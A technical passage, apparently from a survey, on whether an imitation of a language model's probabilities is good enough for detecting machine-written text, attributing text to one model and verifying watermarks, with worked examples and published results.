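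q(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × noise(x).

About 99 of every 100 texts sampled from this copy are rubbish. But q(x) is always at least 0.01 × p(x), so the copy never understates a log-likelihood by more than log 100, or 4.61 nats. Its KL divergence is therefore at most 4.61 nats. That is at most about 0.009 nats per token over 500 tokens, slightly better than the copy whose small errors added up to 5 nats.

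The copy that writes rubbish is the better evaluator of the two. Its noise gives any particular 500-token text a probability of about e⁻⁵⁴¹⁰, which is negligible next to the e⁻⁵⁰⁰ that the original gives its own texts or the e⁻⁷⁵⁰ it gives the student's essay. The log error is therefore almost exactly 4.61 nats on all of these texts, and anyone who knows this can subtract it. Even without the correction, this copy ranks the texts in the right order, while the copy with many small errors gets some of the order wrong.

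The noisy copy's next-token probabilities also become close to the original's once the text has a sensible beginning. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.1 under the original and 1/50,000 under the noise. Seeing that token shifts the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of noise to about 50 to 1 in favour of the original. Theis and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a model whose pictures are mostly noise can still fill in the missing part of a picture well.

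Conversely, a copy can produce good text even when its KL divergence from the original is infinite. If a copy stores a million of the original's replies and picks one at random each time, a reader would find nothing wrong, because the original wrote every reply. But the copy gives probability zero to every reply it hasn't stored, and the original can write such replies, so the KL divergence is infinite. The copy's likelihoods for the stored replies are also wrong. It gives each a probability of one in a million, which is a log-likelihood of −13.8, where the original's might be −500.

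Theis and colleagues describe a similar lookup table of images, then mix it with a good model, using the table 99 percent of the time. The mixture produces convincing pictures and loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood relative to the good model. They conclude that one should test a generative model directly on its intended application.

### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence remains the usual measure for good reasons, the oldest of which comes from data compression. An ideal code gives a text of probability q(x) a length of −log q(x), so probable texts get short codes. If someone designs the code for the copy and uses it on the original's texts, the KL divergence is the average extra length, as Kearns and colleagues note. For the 500-token texts with a KL divergence of 5 nats, that is about 7 bits on top of about 720, or 1 percent. Compression depends on the average length over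 the original's texts, so a 50-nat error in the copy's log-probability for one text in a million hardly matters.

The chain rule splits KL divergence into one term per token, so training can reduce it one next-token prediction at a time. Total variation distance has no comparable formula, and adding up the distances at each token does not give the distance for a long text.

A small KL divergence for the whole text also guarantees that the copy's texts are hard to distinguish from the original's. At 0.01 nats, the total variation distance is at most 0.071, so if someone receives a single text, equally likely to come from the original or the copy, no test can identify the source more than 53.5 percent of the time. A finite KL divergence also rules out the copy that only replays stored replies.

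Chen and colleagues point out that one cannot in general estimate the KL divergence from the original's texts alone, because it depends on p(x). Training minimises the average of −log q(x), which differs from the KL divergence by an unknown constant. We can therefore use this average to tell which of two copies has the smaller KL divergence, but not whether either divergence is small.

A copier who had the original's log-probabilities for the test texts could average the log errors directly, but the copy that gives wrong probabilities to texts in the set A would probably still pass. A test on 10,000 texts from the original has a 99 percent chance of including none from A, in which case the log error would be about one millionth of a nat on every text.

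## Does detecting machine-written text need the original model's probabilities?

An unrelated model's probabilities are often enough to tell whether a machine wrote a text, though the original model's probabilities usually work better. Telling whether one particular model wrote it is harder, and accurate probabilities matter much more for that task.

If a teacher suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay, it matters little which one, so any trait that language models share helps. A company that suspects a rival of reselling its model's output needs to know whether the text came from that particular model, so it needs traits that set the model apart from others.

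### How detectors turn probabilities into a score

The simplest detector computes a text's average log-likelihood per token and flags the text as machine-written if the average is high, because language models tend to write more predictable text than people do. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *DetectGPT* with five open models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, each scoring text it had generated. The average AUROC was 0.83 on news articles and 0.95 on stories.

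Predictability also depends on the topic. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of detectors, repeats a well-known example in which someone asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together, so the answer looks improbable to a detector without access to the prompt, even though a machine wrote it. Later detectors therefore compare a text's log-likelihood with an estimate of what it should be.

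DetectGPT gets its estimate by altering the text. It hides two-word spans until about 15 percent of the words are hidden, and a separate gap-filling model, T5, writes replacements. It does this 100 times, then subtracts the altered versions' average log-likelihood from the original's and divides by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-likelihoods. The idea is that a model's own wording, unlike a person's, sits near a local peak of the model's probabilities, so most changes lower the log-likelihood. If a chatbot's answer has a log-likelihood of −500, and its altered versions average −520 with a standard deviation of 8, the score is 20/8, or 2.5. A student's essay might have a log-likelihood of −750 and altered versions that average −752, for a score of 0.25 with the same standard deviation. On news articles, this method raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.97.

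*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the altered texts with a calculation at each token. The model already computes probabilities for all the possible next tokens, so the detector can compare the actual token with the alternatives without running the model again. Suppose that after "Cats chase" the model gives "mice" a probability of 0.4 and "birds" and "string" 0.3 each, ignoring rarer words. A token drawn from these probabilities has an average log-probability of 0.4 × log 0.4 + 0.6 × log 0.3, or −1.09. "Mice", at −0.92, is 0.17 above the average, and "birds", at −1.20, is 0.11 below it. The detector adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by their standard deviation. Fast-DetectGPT ran about 340 times as fast as DetectGPT. Machine-written texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0.

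Part of this signal comes from a mismatch between sampling and scoring, such as a lower temperature or truncation, both of which favour probable tokens. If a model samples a text at temperature 1 without truncation, and the detector uses exactly the same next-token probabilities, the differences average zero, so a positive average requires some mismatch. Mitchell and colleagues found truncated text slightly easier to detect. Recent Claude models sample at temperature 1 and cut off at most 1 percent of the probability, which leaves little mismatch of this kind.

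Binoculars, the detector that Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, uses two models, A and B. Its score is the ratio

(average of −log B(actual token)) / (average of −log B(token drawn from A)),

where both averages run over the positions in the text. The denominator estimates how surprising the text would be to B if A had chosen each token. An astrophysicist capybara makes both numbers larger, so the ratio changes less than the log-likelihood does. A low ratio suggests a machine. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars could detect text from models unrelated to the two it uses.

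### Evidence that the original helps

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether DetectGPT needs the model that generated the text. They generated passages with GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J, then used each model to score the passages from all three. DetectGPT worked best when the same model generated and scored the text. GPT-J was the largest of the three models but did worst on average as a scorer.

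Bao and colleagues measured how much worse detection gets when a surrogate, GPT-Neo-2.7B, scores the text instead of the model that wrote it. They tested five source models, one of which was GPT-Neo-2.7B itself. For the other four, switching to the surrogate lowered DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.847 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.987 to 0.960. The choice of detector therefore mattered about as much as access to the original model.

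These models are now obsolete, and nobody outside the companies can score an essay with GPT-4 or Claude in this way. *DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used a partial copy of the target model instead. The copy was the open model Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts and replies from the target model, many of them from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It served as the scorer in Fast-DetectGPT. The table gives the AUROC of ordinary Fast-DetectGPT, then that of the version with the partial copy.

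| Text written by | Medical answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.818 → 0.979 | 0.914 → 0.995 | 0.952 → 0.998 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.890 → 0.963 | 0.983 → 0.987 | 0.945 → 0.998 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.931 → 0.985 | not given | not given |

The gains range from 0.004 to 0.16 and could have causes other than copying. The ordinary version scored text with GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is older and smaller than Llama-2-7B, so some of the improvement may come from the better starting model. The surrogate may also have learned patterns that many chatbots share during fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues report that a single detector of this kind can recognise text from several models, which would be surprising if it relied on one model's exact probabilities.

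Other methods try to approximate the original model's probabilities without fine-tuning. *kNNProxy* (2026) adjusts a surrogate's next-token probabilities using passages retrieved from a collection of the original model's output. *Glimpse* (2024) starts from the few probabilities that a commercial service reports and estimates the rest of the distribution. This approach has become less usable as services have stopped reporting log-probabilities.

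### Evidence that a surrogate is enough

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, repeated DetectGPT's pairing test on a much larger scale, with 23 scoring models and 15 generating models. The best fully trained surrogate was OPT-125M (125 million parameters). Its AUROC was on average 0.07 below that of models scoring their own text. On text from ChatGPT, whose probabilities were unavailable, OPT-125M reached 0.81, while OPT-6.7B, a model from the same family about fifty times larger, reached 0.58. Partially trained models also made better surrogates than their fully trained versions.

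Their explanation is that a large, well-trained model predicts human writing well too, so little except its own output stands out as unusually probable. A small model predicts machine writing much better than human writing, even when the machine writing comes from larger models. OPT-125M therefore scores nearly every model's text much like its own, which makes it useful to the teacher but useless to the company.

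Detection still worked somewhat better with models that resembled the original. On text from OPT-6.7B, the model itself scored 0.91, its smaller relatives 0.87 to 0.89, the smallest GPT-Neo 0.86 and a GPT-2 model of the same size 0.84. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that the gap between GPT-Neo and GPT-2 comes from training data, since the OPT and GPT-Neo families were trained on the same collection and GPT-2 was not.

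A more recent study, *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used Qwen2-0.5B, a surrogate with half a billion parameters, to score text from six frontier models. The six models had rewritten human passages under instructions meant to defeat detectors. Among the models the study counts as closed, the AUROC was 0.796 for GPT-5.4, 0.813 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.827 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.841 for MiniMax-M2.7. For the open models GLM-5.0 and Kimi-K2.5, it was 0.862 and 0.865. The study puts the difference between closed and open models at 3 to 7 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC.

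That difference does not measure how much worse detection is without the original's probabilities. The same Qwen model scored all six, so the detector had no more access to GLM-5.0's probabilities than to GPT-5.4's. The test shows that one small surrogate can work across many originals, but not how much better the originals would have done.

Li and colleagues' detector was a classifier trained on 500 pairs of human texts and their machine-polished versions. It used the surrogate's internal representation of the text as well as the token probabilities. Its average AUROC was 0.834, which fell to 0.746 when it used the probabilities alone. Untrained detectors that used the same surrogate did no better than guessing on these texts, with 0.464 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.486 for Binoculars.

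*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) presents SurpMark, a detector designed on the assumption that the scoring model's probabilities will be wrong.

1. A surrogate, usually GPT-2 Large, computes how surprising each token is, meaning its negative log-probability.
2. SurpMark sorts these values into six or seven levels, from predictable to highly surprising.
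3. It counts how often each level follows each other level, which turns the text into a small table of transition frequencies.
4. It compares that table with two reference tables, one made from 300 human texts and one from 300 machine texts, and reports which is closer.

SurpMark detects patterns such as a language model's tendency to follow a surprising token immediately with a very predictable one. A surrogate model can reveal this pattern even when its absolute probabilities are wrong. On text from GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark reached an AUROC of 0.81, while Fast-DetectGPT with a surrogate reached 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

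SurpMark still uses a likelihood ratio. Chen and Khisti prove that its score equals the logarithm of such a ratio if the sequence of surprise levels is a Markov chain, in which each level depends only on the one before. Two small tables estimated from samples replace the unknown distributions of human and machine writing. In the main tests, the machine reference texts came from the same model as the suspect texts, so SurpMark needed samples from that model but not its probabilities. It performed almost as well when the reference texts covered a different subject. On restaurant and shop reviews, for example, the AUROC was 0.90 with reviews as references and 0.88 with stories.

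### A direct comparison on recent models

*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) compares the same detectors run with a surrogate model and with the original. The models wrote by following an instruction, as chatbots do, whereas most earlier tests had a model continue the opening of a human text. The detectors did not see the instruction. The surrogate was Qwen3.5-2B, and detectors that need two models used its untuned and instruction-tuned versions. Each figure below is an AUROC averaged over seven collections of text.

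| Text written by | Best detector, surrogate | Best detector, original | Binoculars, surrogate | Binoculars, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.837 | 0.947 | 0.436 | 0.947 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.521 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.897 | 0.949 | 0.699 | 0.949 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.895 | 0.938 | 0.618 | 0.779 |

Binoculars is a useful detector with the original model but does about as well as chance with a surrogate, at least on the two OLMo models. Someone who has only a surrogate can choose another detector, and then the loss is between 0.04 and 0.11. Picking the best detector after seeing the results somewhat inflates the scores in both columns.

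The original model's more accurate probabilities do not help every detector. Wang and colleagues' own detector was usually the best with a surrogate, but on OLMo 3.1 32B its performance fell from 0.887 to 0.744 when the original was the scorer. It measures the scorer's uncertainty about the next token at each position and gives a high score to texts in which that uncertainty has sharp peaks relative to its average. Machine text tends to have long predictable stretches broken by a few tokens where the continuation could go several ways, while uncertainty in human text varies more gently. Switching to the original also lowered Fast-DetectGPT's performance on Gemma 4, from 0.693 to 0.466, but raised it on OLMo 3.1 32B, from 0.515 to 0.913.

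Which surrogate a detector uses can matter as much as whether it uses a surrogate or the original model. On text from OLMo 3.1 32B, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.230, far worse than guessing, with Gemma 4 31B as the surrogate, and 0.825 with Falcon-7B, an older and much weaker model. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same advantage for weak surrogates three years earlier.

Even with a perfect copy, a copier might not get the figures in the "original" columns. The detectors that gained most compare two models, and Wang and colleagues gave them both the instruction-tuned original and the untuned base model its developers started from. Querying a chatbot yields a copy of the tuned model only, so the copier would have to pair it with some other base model. Wang and colleagues did not test that combination.

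### What a small KL divergence guarantees for a detector

Suppose a detector scores a text x by comparing the copy q with a fixed reference model r:

score(x) = log q(x) − log r(x).

A high score means that the copy finds the text more probable than the reference model does. To see what the copy's errors do, write p for the original and split the score into two parts:

score(x) = [log p(x) − log r(x)] − [log p(x) − log q(x)].

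Averaged over texts that the original writes, each bracket is a KL divergence, so

average score on the original's texts = KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖q).

With the original itself as the scorer, the average would be KL(p‖r). Using the copy costs exactly KL(p‖q), which is small for a good copy. For human writing, with distribution h, the same step gives

average score on human texts = KL(h‖r) − KL(h‖q).

The last term measures how badly the copy predicts human writing, and a small KL(p‖q) puts no useful limit on it.

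Using the copy's probabilities instead of the original's can make detection less accurate. Suppose that for 500-token texts, KL(p‖r) is 60 nats and KL(p‖q) is 5 nats. The original's texts then score 60 on average with the original's probabilities and 55 with the copy's. If KL(h‖r) is 100 nats and KL(h‖p) is 150 nats, human texts average −50 with the original's probabilities. If the copy overstates the log-likelihood of human texts by 50 nats on average, KL(h‖q) is 100 nats and their average score rises to 0. The gap between the two groups' averages therefore shrinks from 110 nats to 55. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 nats, the AUROC falls from 0.995 to 0.90.

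An error of this size may barely affect KL(p‖q) if the original model generates such texts rarely enough. For example, if their total probability were e⁻⁶⁰, the error would add only about 0.00005 nats.

The error could also help detection. A copy that understated the log-likelihood of human texts by 50 nats would lower their average score to −100 and widen the distance to 155. The copies that LeBrun and colleagues measured overstated log-likelihood, which would hurt detection, but they did so on scrambled sentences rather than human writing.

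The guarantee limits how many machine-written texts a detector misses by using the copy's probabilities. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats for the whole text and the detector's threshold is lowered by 4.61 nats, it will miss at most 0.28 percent of the original's texts that the exact probabilities would have caught, because the copy understates the probability of at most that share by a factor of 100 or more. The guarantee does not limit how many students' essays will be flagged at the lower threshold.

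The user can measure the copy's false-alarm rate without the original model. A school could use the copy to score a few thousand human essays, which are easy to collect, and set the threshold so that only 1 percent of them raise an alarm. A copy that misjudges human writing would then catch fewer machine-written essays at the same false-alarm rate. This works only if the collected essays resemble the ones under suspicion. Wang and colleagues found that their detector scored human answers full of medical terminology as machine-like, and they cite earlier evidence that detectors are biased against non-native writers.

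Zeng and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for their fine-tuned surrogate. Let Δ be the gap between machine and human texts in Fast-DetectGPT's score. Their theorem gives conditions under which the surrogate's score for a text is, with high probability, within Δ/3 of the original's. Even if the surrogate scores machine text Δ/3 too low and human text Δ/3 too high, a gap of Δ/3 remains. But the result depends on an assumption about how much fine-tuning data the surrogate needs, and it must hold for human texts as well as the target's output to protect human texts from being flagged as machine-written.

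### Attributing a text to one model

Attribution needs more accurate probabilities because the alternative to the original may be another model that closely resembles it, such as an earlier version or a rival that learned from its output. Let p′ be such a sibling, and suppose that the investigator can score texts with p′ exactly but has only a copy of p. The natural score is log q(x) − log p′(x), with a positive score pointing to the original. By the same calculation as before, the average on the original's texts is

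KL(p‖p′) − KL(p‖q).

If the sibling differs from the original by 8 nats over a 500-token text and the copy differs by 5, the average score is 3, instead of the 8 that the exact weights would give. If the sibling differs by only 4 nats, the average is −1, and the test will tend to attribute the original's own texts to the sibling. The average is negative whenever the copy differs from the original more than the sibling does. With the exact weights, KL(p‖q) is zero, so the average is positive for any sibling that differs from the original at all.

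Longer texts do not fix the errors in a copy's probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) derives limits on both kinds of error for tests based on log-probabilities, and it treats the minimum length of the text as one of the main choices in designing such a test. With exact probabilities, extra length helps because evidence accumulates from token to token, but with a copy the errors accumulate too. If the copy differs from the original by 0.010 nats per token and the sibling differs from the original by 0.008, a longer text only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer. An investigator who has known texts from both models can score them to correct the threshold, but the test then relies partly on samples.

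*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents Anubis, a tool that takes a set of computer programs and tests whether most of them or very few came from a particular model. Samples alone generally wouldn't be enough, because two sets of long texts almost never share a text. Anubis therefore uses the probabilities the model assigns to texts as well as samples from it.

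Anubis draws new samples from the model and computes the model's probability for each of them and for each text being tested. It sorts the texts into buckets, each covering a factor of two in probability, and checks whether the two sets fill the buckets in similar proportions. Different models can fill the buckets in the same proportions, so Anubis also compares the texts within each bucket. With about 2,000 samples, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 in telling apart code from models such as DeepSeek-Coder and Stable-Code, provided that the two cases it had to distinguish were far enough apart, for example the model having written at least 85 percent of the programs or at most 15 percent.

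Canonne and colleagues allow for an imperfect evaluator, but its answer must lie between 1 − η and 1 + η times the true probability for every text. With η at 0.1, the log error cannot exceed about 0.105 nats. A copy whose log errors average 5 nats on 500-token texts would put a typical text about seven buckets away from the right one.

The bucket comparison can tolerate such errors better than this suggests. If the new samples come from the original and the same copy scores both sets, a text gets the same wrong bucket whichever set it is in. Texts from the original would therefore still fill the buckets in the same proportions as the new samples, apart from chance. The errors could make the test less sensitive, but they would not make it reject the original's texts more often. This no longer holds if the investigator has lost access to the original and draws the new samples from the copy.

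### Comparing many samples instead

Some questions about a model's identity can be answered without probabilities. For example, a customer may suspect that a service is running a cheaper or altered version of the model they pay for. They can send it as many prompts as their budget allows and compare its replies with those from a trusted copy of the weights.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. It measures how similar two replies are based on the number of positions at which their characters or tokens differ. If both sets come from the same distribution, replies should be about as similar across the two sets as within each set. To find out how large a difference chance alone would produce, the test shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates. Because it measures degrees of similarity,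 it doesn't need the same long reply to appear twice.

*DiFR* (2025), a later paper on checking model providers, contrasts this with a test by Zhu and colleagues that uses both samples and probabilities. For each prompt, the test takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from a reference model on the customer's own computer. It then ranks all the replies by how probable their tokens are under the reference model. If the service is running the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts its ranks should be evenly spread. The customer needs probabilities from the reference model but not from the service.

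Samples work best when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) tests providers of AI agents by giving the model situations where it must choose one of a few tools, such as a search or a calculator, and recording how often it picks each. These frequencies form a fingerprint, and the distance between two fingerprints depends only on how much their frequencies differ. Given enough samples, this test can detect any difference in how two models choose tools.

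These sample-based tests wouldn't help the teacher, who has a single essay and usually doesn't know what prompt produced it. Comparing samples can show which model a service is running, but attributing one existing text requires some model to score it.

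## Which watermarks need model probabilities to be verified?

Checking most watermarks requires a secret key but not the model. A detector that also has the model's probabilities can catch more short or predictable texts, and for a few watermarks built into a model's weights, the standard test compares probabilities. The provider already has the key and the model, so a copy of the model would be most useful to an outsider, such as a court or a university, that received only the key.

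### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in 2023, and many later schemes are variations on it. Before the model chooses each token, the service uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the green list always contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary. The service then adds a constant δ to the green tokens' logits, which are the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. This multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ, before the service rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. With δ = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so the watermark would raise a combined green-token probability of 0.5 to 0.88.

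A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the standard score, as Bahri and Wieting give it, is

(G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens scores 4.2. Chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 90,000 texts.

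This formula doesn't use model probabilities. Someone writing without the key chooses words independently of the lists, so about half of them will be green, however unusual the writing is.

### The Gumbel watermark

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark in 2022 that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. The service uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability (Lattimore, 2026, *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*).

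Suppose that after "Cats chase" the model gives "mice" a probability of 0.4 and "birds" and "string" 0.3 each, and that their values of u are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The three results are 0.18, 0.70 and 0.005, so the service writes "birds". Over random draws of u, this rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

A detector with the key recomputes u for each token in the text. In human text, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in watermarked text it tends to be high, because a high u makes a token more likely to be chosen. Aaronson's score adds up −log(1 − u), which averages 1 per token for human text. When the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens, the chosen token's u is the larger of two random numbers, and the average rises to 1.5. If every choice in a 200-token text were like this, the expected score would be 300. Human text of that length would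 average 200, with a standard deviation of about 14.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* describes the general arrangement.

In this 2023 paper, the provider shares a random key with the detector, which tests whether the text is statistically independent of the key. One such test, used in *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025), computes a score for the text with the real key and again with many new random keys. Because the new keys have no connection with the text, the share of them that score at least as high as the real key is a p-value, the probability that an unwatermarked text would score so high by chance.

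All of these tests require the key, which a copy learned by querying does not include. Someone who stole the exact weights would also lack the key if the provider stored it separately, because the weights contain neither the green lists nor the values of u.

### When the key alone is too weak

A watermark can only influence tokens that the model might have chosen differently. Bahri and Wieting contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian hiking trail. The haiku can be worded in many more ways, so its watermark is easier to detect. The usual measure of this variability is entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens the model might choose. Code and mathematics tend to have low entropy, and training a model to follow instructions can lower it further.

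The Gumbel watermark can be detected in much shorter text if the detector can skip tokens that the model was certain of. Suppose that one token in ten is an even choice between two words and the other nine are certain. The watermark raises Aaronson's score by an average of 0.05 per token, but each certain token adds as much random variation as an uncertain one. The text would need about 6,400 tokens for its score to exceed the human average by four standard deviations. If the detector could skip the certain tokens, 640 would be enough.

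Skipping the positions where the model was nearly certain requires some knowledge of its probabilities, but Lattimore points out that a rough surrogate would be enough, since it only has to identify those positions. This argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it. Lattimore also proves a limit on detecting watermarks that leave the probabilities unchanged on average, which applies even to a detector with the original model. In this example, no test could keep both kinds of error below 1 percent with fewer than about 46 tokens.

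Samples can also help verify a watermark. Bahri and Wieting trained a classifier on human and machine writing and combined its score with the watermark's. Accuracy rose from 75 percent to over 95 percent on the lowest-entropy fifth of prompts.

### Adding the model's probabilities

A detector with the key and the original model's unwatermarked probabilities can calculate how probable each token was with the watermark and without it. In *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) score each token by the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test does better if both probabilities are right.

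For a green-list watermark, the score is simple. Let g be the total unmarked probability of the green tokens at some position. The watermark multiplies the probability of a green token by e^δ and then divides every probability by 1 + (e^δ − 1)g so that they sum to one. The token's own probability cancels from the ratio, which leaves

score = δ·1[green] − log(1 + (e^δ − 1)g),

where 1[green] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. With δ = 2, the scores are as follows.

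| Probability of a green token, g | Green token adds | Red token adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.72 | −0.28 |
| 0.50 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| 0.95 | +0.04 | −1.96 |

Suppose the variable in a programming loop is almost always named "i", but "i" is red at this position and the text contains a green "j" instead. In a simple count, this "j" adds one green token, like any other. In the likelihood ratio, it counts three times as much as a green token at a position where red and green would be equally likely without the watermark, because here a green token would have been very unlikely without it.

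*Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this score on code, mathematics and news. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts each detector caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| Text and model | Green count | Likelihood ratio, real prompt | Likelihood ratio, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval code, StarCoder2-7B | 10.9 | 63.9 | 29.8 |
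| MBPP code, StarCoder2-7B | 8.0 | 43.6 | 28.9 |
| School mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | 8.0 | 91.0 | 27.3 |
| News, Llama-2-7B | 99.6 | 100 | not given |

On news, detection with the key alone was nearly perfect, and probabilities added almost nothing. On code and mathematics, probabilities improved detection substantially, but much of the improvement disappeared when the detector did not know the prompt. In a cheating case the prompt is often the exam question, so the detector may well have it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a smaller surrogate model could supply the probabilities, but report no accuracy figures for one.

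Model probabilities help detect watermarks in short texts for a similar reason, since a few dozen tokens provide little evidence for a simple score. In *A Likelihood Based Approach for Watermark Detection*, Li, Li and Zhang (2025) combined the key with next-token probabilities and tested the method on text from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When the texts were short and unedited, it caught on average about 65 percent more of the watermarked ones than the baseline method did. They also studied how to estimate the probabilities when the detector does not have them.

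### Allowing for wrong probabilities

Changing a single word can ruin the likelihood ratio test for one of Hu and colleagues' watermarks. The service uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary, then lays the tokens end to end on a line of length one, giving each token a length equal to its probability. It discards the left half of the line and doubles the right half. A token wholly in the right half scores log 2, or 0.69, while a token wholly in the left half now has probability zero and scores minus infinity. If someone changes one word and the new word falls wholly in the left half, the score for the whole text becomes minus infinity, however strong the evidence from the other words.

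Hu and colleagues' remedy is a maximin score. It assumes that the true watermarked probabilities at each position may differ from the calculated ones by a total variation distance of up to d, and it chooses the token scores that give the most evidence in the worst case within that range. They intended it for edited text and for cases where the prompt or temperature is unknown. Errors in a copied model could cause the same kind of difference, but they would also affect the unmarked probabilities, which the method treats as exact.

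The right d is usually unknown, so the detector tries several values and raises its threshold to compensate. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and ten values of d, the threshold is log 100 + log 10, or 6.9. With the shuffling watermark, the score rose by an average of 0.22 per token for machine-written summaries and 0.11 for translations, so a typical summary would pass after about 31 tokens and a typical translation after about 65.

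### How accurate a copy would have to be

Many errors that would ruin a log-likelihood have little effect on the green-list score. For each token, the score uses only one number from the model, the green list's total probability g. An error in g changes the score by at most e^δ − 1 times that error, so with δ = 2, an error of 0.01 changes it by at most 0.064 nats. Because g is the probability of a set of tokens, its error is at most the total variation distance between the copy's and the original's next-token distributions. Even if g is completely wrong, the score for one token is off by at most δ.

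A copy that gives "thermostats" a probability of 0.000001 instead of 0.0001 after "Cats chase" has a log error of 4.6 nats on that token. But this error changes g by less than 0.0001 and the watermark score by less than 0.001 nats.

A copy's small errors in g should largely cancel over a text, because the green lists are random and have no connection to those errors. If a copy has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance per token to about 0.07, which allows an average score error of 0.45 nats. If the errors cancel as independent errors would, the total over 200 tokens is typically around 6 nats or less, compared with an expected score of 66 for a watermarked text with g = 0.5 throughout. The total could reach 90 nats, but only if the copy's errors lined up with the green lists at nearly every position.

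The Gumbel watermark is less forgiving, because its likelihood ratio uses the probability of the token that actually appears. Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, gives a derivation from which the ratio for a token with probability p and random number u follows:

(1/p) × u^(1/p − 1).

If watermarked text contains "thermostats" and the detector uses the correct probability of 0.0001, the logarithm of this ratio averages about +8.2. If the detector uses the copy's probability of 0.000001 instead, the average is about −86, and one such token could hide the watermark in an entire page. Overstating the probability does much less harm. If the copy gave the token a probability of 0.01, the average would still be about +4.6. Replacing every very small probability with a fixed minimum could therefore protect a detector against understated probabilities.

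### False alarms on human text

Hu and colleagues prove that an unwatermarked text reaches a total score of t with probability at most e^(−t). Their proof assumes that the text was sampled from the original model without the watermark, which is not true of human writing. The bound holds only if the average of e^score is at most 1 at every position.

With a green-list watermark, human writing can break this condition even if the detector has the exact weights. Suppose the original model gives "mice" a probability near 1 as the next token, but a person writes "thermostats". Each word is green half the time. With δ = 2, the score is +2 if only "thermostats" is green, −2 if only "mice" is green, and about 0 otherwise. The average of e^score is about 2.4, so each such word weakens the bound by that factor.

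Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much weaker detection becomes when the detector treats human text as if the model had written it. They could not know the true probabilities of human writing, so they imitated it by adding random noise to the logits of Llama-2-7B, enough to make the text about as improbable under the model as human code. Watermarked and unwatermarked texts then differed by an average of 16 nats when the detector used the model's own probabilities for unwatermarked text, and by 89 nats when it used the true, noisy probabilities. Much of that gain probably has little to do with the watermark, because a detector with both distributions can tell the two models' writing apart without any key.

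*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* removes the problem of false alarms by redrawing the key. Its p-value is valid for any score, including one that uses a model's probabilities, because a person's text is equally unrelated to the real key and the redrawn ones. Any errors in the copy's probabilities are the same for every key, so they don't invalidate the p-value.

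Even the redrawing is unnecessary for watermarks that leave the probabilities unchanged on average. Averaged over keys, any given token is as probable with the watermark as without it, so the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 whoever wrote the text, even when the detector calculates both probabilities from a copy. The Gumbel ratio also averages 1 over random values of u, whatever number the detector uses for p. The detector has to skip repeated phrases, because they reuse the same random numbers. If it does, using a bad copy will make it miss more watermarked texts but, unlike in detection without a watermark, will not lead to more false accusations.

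### Getting more from the key alone

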